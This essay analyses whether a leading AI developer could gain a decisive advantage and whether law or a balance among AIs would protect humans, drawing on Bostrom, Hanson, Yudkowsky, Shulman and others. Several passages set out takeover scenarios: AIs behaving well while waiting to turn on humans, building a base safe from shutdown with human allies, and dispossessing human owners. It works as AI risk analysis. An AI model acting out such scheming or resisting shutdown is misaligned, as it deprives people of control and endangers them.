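In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a superintelligent AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that this depends on how the project's lead over its rivals compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts only days, the leader will probably finish it before any rival begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

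A calculation can make the comparison exact. It assumes that an advance is worth 160 points, equal to ten years of progress at 16 points a year, and that the follower goes through the same advance six months later. It ignores any progress before or after the advance.

| Length of the advance | Largest gap | Time between the leader's finish and the follower's start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 points | None |
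| 2 years | 40 points | None |
| 1 year | 80 points | None |
| 6 months | 160 points | None |
| 1 month | 160 points | 5 months |

If an advance takes longer than the follower's lag, the follower begins the same advance before the leader finishes, so the gap is always smaller than the whole advance. Once the advance takes less time than the lag, speeding it up further lets the leader hold its full lead for longer but doesn't widen the gap. If the advance ends, the gap closes again because the follower keeps improving after the leader has stopped.

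A large capability gap gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader can turn capability into power before the follower catches up. Five months might be enough to break into a great many computers, but not to build an army of robots. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it didn't use them to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and many Americans would have opposed such a war. But unlike a bomb, an AI that is good at research can lengthen its own lead by helping to design better AI.

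A leader could also use its lead to slow everyone else down. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes how a company with a large advantage in hacking might disable or take over other people's military AI systems. She also considers a slower route in which a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI makes trillions of dollars a year. If it could keep the monopoly and grow faster than everyone else for long enough, it would own nearly everything.

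If the ratio of the company's wealth to everyone else's doubled every year, the company would need about 13 years to go from 1 percent of the world's wealth to 99 percent. This route would require a much longer lead than six months or a far greater difference in growth. Hadshar herself notes many complications that make this route less likely. No company today earns even 1 percent of the world's income.

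### Forecasts of a rapid advance

Whether an advance could take less time than rivals need to catch up depends largely on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research. Better AI would then do better research, which would lead to better AI. Software could improve especially fast, because that doesn't require new chip factories.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, tried in 2025 to estimate how large such a software-driven advance would be. They gave it about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of ordinary AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. At 16 points a year, three years of progress is 48 points. If that took a year, a follower with a six-month lag would fall at most 24 points behind, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ten years of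 progress in one year would give the gap of 80 points. On these estimates, the gap would probably become much larger than today's, but the largest gaps are unlikely.

The AI Futures Project expects the advance to begin very soon. In its November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues all said that an AI able to replace a company's entire staff of human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

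METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a result that had a probability of less than 4 percent in their most aggressive earlier forecast. They then extend several trends into the future. The trend in the quality of AI's research judgement points to the automated researcher arriving in mid-to-late 2027, while the trend in employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them points to mid-2028. These methods rest on much of the same recent evidence, so they do not independently confirm one another, and a mistake in METR's estimate would affect several of them.

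Others reacted to the report in a similar way. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

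Erdil has argued in earlier work that AI research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on ideas. If so, the field is like the research group that could at most double its output by thinking faster, and millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against an early limit, but rapid progress could still reach one later.

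An early start also doesn't guarantee a fast advance. AI could begin to replace researchers in 2027 and then take five years to get far beyond them. A six-month lag would then be only a tenth of that period. For premise 5, how long the advance takes matters more than when it starts, and forecasters have much less evidence about how long it will take.

### Would followers speed up too?

The calculations so far use a fixed lag of six months, but the lag might shrink as research gets faster, because followers also use AI to do research. If AI made every step of catching up ten times as fast, a six-month lag would shrink to about 18 days, and the gap would stay at 8 points even though the leader was gaining 160 points a year.

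Some steps would be harder to speed up. Suppose half of the six months goes on research and half on waiting for a training run. If only the research becomes ten times as fast, the lag falls to 3.3 months and the gap settles at 44 points. But the leader also has to wait for training runs, which might keep it from speeding up tenfold. The gap becomes very large only if the leader finds methods of improving its AI without long training runs, and the follower can't quickly copy those methods.

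How quickly rivals catch up also depends on which AI they can use for research. While the leader sells access to its best model, rivals can use it to write code and plan experiments, so they get much of the speed-up right away. If the leader keeps the model private, rivals have to use one that is several months older, and the faster models improve, the worse that older model is by comparison. Secrecy would therefore hurt rivals most during rapid advances, when they most need to catch up.

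Computing power gives the leader a further advantage. A company with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many AI researchers and more experiments for them to learn from. Epoch AI thinks this effect was at most noticeable in April 2026 but could widen the gap in the next few years, even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. Rivals would then take longer to catch up.

Hadshar lists developments that would help followers instead. The rapid advance might not happen, or might lose momentum. Progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on giving models more computing time for each answer, which could allow many more companies to reach the front. Governments might also intervene. In a scenario she invents to illustrate the danger, the US government merges all American AI development into a single project, which would end the race between American companies by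 removing the rivals who might have kept the leader in check.

A follower that stole the leader's parameters would still be behind if it had fewer chips. Its AI would be equally capable, but with a tenth as many chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

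## Where humans stand if AI systems balance one another

Published research, distillation and stolen parameters help one AI developer catch up with another because the same methods and programs work on anyone's chips, but they don't improve a human brain. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that even if AIs traded improvements to their own minds, a person couldn't install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. The spread of AI advances can therefore close the gap between AIs while the gap between AIs and unaided humans keeps growing. Suppose the leading AI gains 16 points a year on Epoch AI's index and its rivals stay 8 points behind. After ten years, all of them will have gained 160 points relative to an unaided person whose ability hasn't changed.

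The AIs might then restrain one another as Hart thought people do, while humans would be in the position of the weak creatures Hume described. A balance among the AIs would not necessarily protect humans.

### Hanson's case for shared rules

In a debate with Yudkowsky that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson argued that a balance among AI systems could protect humans. Hanson thinks the bonds that hold families and small groups together are of little use in a large society. Strangers cooperate because they dislike risk, because fighting destroys the resources they want, and because institutions such as property rights enforce deals that benefit both sides. In his view, AIs would need such institutions too, and would avoid exterminating humans mainly because doing so would threaten the rules that kept the peace among themselves.

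Hanson expects humans to keep only a modest share of the world's wealth. He thinks AIs would refuse to enforce a legal system that gave most future income to a few "ancients", but would probably enforce limited rights to resources such as land or sunlight. Even a tiny fraction of an enormous economy would be plenty to live on. In Overcoming Bias' *Prefer law to values*, he compares humans to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so their neighbours' respect for the law matters more to them than shared values. But the comparison works only if the AIs apply the same law to humans as they do among themselves.

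Guive Assadi defends a similar view. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he accepts a scenario in which AIs do nearly all the work and sell us what they make, while humans live off the proceeds of land or companies. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* adds that AIs that owned property would have something to lose by rebelling.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue for AI rights. In their view, today's law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does. Both would lose a great deal in the conflict. They think that letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm could make such a conflict less likely.

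### Why robbing one group might endanger the rest

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay prompted by Hanson's claim, explains how such rules could hold. Law works as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. A majority could break the promise and rob a minority, but the plotters would have to recruit that majority before anybody reported them. If each recruit has a 1 percent chance of reporting the plot, a plot that needs 3 recruits has a 97 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs 100 has a 37 percent chance.

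Successful plotters would also have to live with the precedent they had set. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − h). But suppose the robbery also creates a probability q that any given AI will later lose everything in the same way. An AI gains on average only if

(1 − q)/(1 − h) > 1, which means q < h

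If humans own half of everything, AIs gain by robbing them unless doing so creates a risk of at least 50 percent. If humans own 1 percent, a risk of just over 1 percent is enough to deter the AIs. The modest retirement income Hanson describes would therefore be safer than a large fortune.

But if q is close to zero, even a little wealth is worth taking. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, q is most likely to be that low when an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. An AI could then expect other AIs to join in robbing humans, and treat the robbery as a special case that wouldn't be repeated against AIs. The essay recommends blurring the line, for example with many kinds of robots and human-robot combinations under one set of laws.

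The number of separate agents matters too, because three very powerful agents can organise a takeover more easily than millions of weaker ones. A few companies make the leading AI models today, and a million copies of one model might behave like a single agent.

### The reply from Yudkowsky and Shulman

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that AIs could easily distinguish themselves from humans. He called it a "trivial coordination problem" for them to exclude us from the system, since we would be slow, defenceless and of no use to them. He thinks human economies rely on an evolved sense of honour because people can't watch everyone who might cheat them. An AI that could monitor all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code would have less need for honour, and perhaps for rules that cover everybody.

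Hanson replied that instincts help mainly with people we deal with locally, and that we rely on institutions on a large scale. He thought it would be far from easy for AIs to coordinate to exterminate humans while keeping those institutions intact.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that two AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours without contradiction. In its analogy, a man takes eggs from a hen in his barn, and his neighbours don't conclude that he is a thief. The AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. Humans couldn't join such a deal, because we couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat us.

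Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. We can expect the human residents to end up in charge without knowing when they will revolt. This is a good argument against humans owning nearly everything forever, but Hanson doesn't expect that either. It is a weaker argument against the mice owning one small field. Yudkowsky asked Hanson how AIs would replace a legal system that favoured a few ancients. Hanson said he would consider writing about it, but he didn't explain in that exchange how AIs could cancel the large claims without endangering the small ones.

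Where humans stand may depend on how mixed human and AI property has become. If AIs spend decades in the human property system, many might own shares in the same companies as people, or lend money to them. Cancelling human claims would then cost those AIs money and start disputes among them. But AIs that planned ahead could separate their property from ours before they moved against us.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, questioned whether the strong would have any selfish reason to spare the weak. His examples involved computer emulations of human brains, or "ems". People usually gain from sparing a weaker group because they can trade with it or tax it. Shulman argued that these reasons no longer apply once the group's work is worth less than it costs to keep its members alive.

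Suppose the land and energy that support one person could run ten AIs, each as productive as that person. Trading with the person would add at most one person's output to the economy, while seizing the resources would add the output of ten people. The standard economic result that two sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything assumes that neither can take what the other has.

Shulman also doubted that legal ownership would protect people who had no force to back it up. He said that most genocides in the past hundred years involved expropriating and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. That is a rough generalisation, though it fits the Armenians of the Ottoman Empire and the Jews of Germany.

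He thought Hanson faced a dilemma. In Hanson's scenario, owners would routinely evict ems from their hardware to make room for better workers. If the ems could resist, they would probably seize their owners' wealth. If the owners could make them submit, somebody could use the same methods to build an obedient army of ems and take over the world.

Hanson answered that owners could prevent most revolts by much milder means, such as introducing new versions slowly so that fewer ems faced eviction at once. He also warned that a technology race can turn into a total war simply because enough people expect one.

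The argument that war is wasteful weakens as the capability gap grows. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein observes that bargaining models don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in the conflict. His analysis covers AIs roughly as powerful as humans. Even then, he thinks the two sides would find it hard to agree on limits to war, because each must have something similar that the other can leave alone, such as cities or civilians, and AIs may have neither.

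One of Goldstein's remedies is to give AIs territory, or even a democratic state of their own. That would give them something to lose, but also create the kind of clear division that *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against.

### Karnofsky on the balance of power

Karnofsky replied to the balance-of-power objection that a balance among AIs wouldn't help humans if the AIs worked together against us. On Cold Takes, he compares that situation to the period before a revolution. AIs might mostly behave well for years while people gave them more work, more robots and perhaps weapons, then turn on humans once they saw a real chance of winning together.

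Humans could still attack the data centres, so the AIs would first need a base safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent one for them in return for money or a promise of better treatment later. Once the base had enough weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

If the AIs were divided instead, one side might want humans as allies, but a very weak ally doesn't help much. Suppose two groups of AIs have strengths of 50 each and humans have a strength of 1. Under the contest function with an exponent of 4, humans would raise their allies' chance of winning from 50 to only 52 percent. Humans would be more useful allies if they still controlled something the AIs needed, such as power stations or chip factories.

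### Weak parties among strong ones

In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the others. They divided the rest in 1793 and 1795, and Poland disappeared from the map until 1918.

Belgium benefited from a similar rivalry. The great powers guaranteed its neutrality in 1839, largely because none of them wanted another to control it. Germany invaded anyway in 1914, but Britain then entered the war, and Belgium regained its independence. Rivalry protects a weak country when each strong one would rather leave it alone than let a rival have it. It offers much less protection when the strong countries can agree on how to divide the weak one, and AIs might find it fairly easy to agree on shares of land, energy and chips.

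Hanson's view fits Tuvalu, a Pacific state with about 10,000 people and no army, which earns money from fishing licences and its .tv internet addresses. Stronger countries could easily seize it, but they benefit from a general rule against conquest and would gain little by breaking it. Tuvalu is also a member of the United Nations, as are the countries that could conquer it.

The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia still gave the land to white settlers by lottery. The army drove most of the Cherokee west in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 died. White Georgians' own land titles remained secure, so breaking the rules for one group did not endanger everyone.

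European governments went further at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed, with no African representatives present, on rules for claiming African territory. Ethiopia remained independent because it could fight. It defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, using many rifles bought from Europeans, whose competition with one another for influence had given Ethiopia access to their weapons.

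Animals have had even less protection from human law. The dodo was of little use to people and died out within about a century of Dutch sailors arriving. Chickens are useful, so there are more than 20 billion of them, but most live a few weeks before slaughter. Competition between farmers has often made the chickens' lives worse, because crowded birds are cheaper to keep. Pets and some wild species do better because people care about them, but an AI might not care about us in the same way.

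Compassion also makes the human cases hard to interpret. People don't rob the elderly on a large scale, but this is weak evidence that law would restrain an AI, since many people love their grandparents and everyone expects to grow old. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* proposes looking at groups that many people would be happy to rob, such as hated minorities. It tentatively suggests that even these groups usually do better with law than without it. The Cherokee case shows that such a group can still do very badly when a clear line divides it from everybody else and its land is worth taking.

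### Keeping pace by using AI

Humans might avoid becoming the weak party by using AI themselves, as Ethiopia used European rifles. Grace's example of the artist with an image generator showed why AI agents should be compared with humans who have current tools. She lists three advantages an agent might still have over a person with an equally capable tool. First, it may be impossible to build the tool without creating an agent. Second, an agent can take the final goal into account at every step, while a tool handles only its part of the work. Third, an agent can use a skill in its own mind more quickly than a person can use a separate device.

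Grace thinks the gap between AI systems and humans with tools could be small for large, important tasks, where people have time to use their tools, and wider for fast exchanges. For example, someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large investment can take the time to find a calculator. Grace doesn't claim that humans with tools would win, but a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower, giving people more time to prevent it.

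This helps people only if their AI systems serve them faithfully. Grace regards lack of trust as a handicap for AI agents, since an employer who can't tell what an AI values may prefer a person with simpler tools. But competition could put that employer at a disadvantage. A person who spends a minute checking each decision can check 480 in an eight-hour day. If a rival's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, the person has to fall behind or let their own AI make most decisions unchecked. People who delegate this much depend on their AI being loyal and as capable as their rival's.

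Researchers have begun to measure what happens when a person's AI agent is weaker than the other side's. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had AI models bargain over the prices of real consumer products. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. An older model, GPT-3.5, earned the least as a seller and paid the most as a buyer. Some agents agreed to prices above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost.

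Anthropic tried this in *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. In some rounds, Anthropic randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold items for about $2.70 more than Haiku and bought them for about $2.50 less, an advantage of roughly 12 or 13 percent on an average price of around $20.

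The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as the others did. People's instructions about how to bargain also made no clear difference to prices, so users could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain harder.

The stakes were low, the participants were colleagues, and even the weaker agents mostly made deals that their users found acceptable. But people who don't notice a loss have no reason to look for a better agent, and small losses can add up. A trader who put all their money into each of ten successive deals and lost 12 percent each time would end up with 28 percent of the original sum. Neither experiment tested a disloyal agent, which might hide much larger losses from its user.
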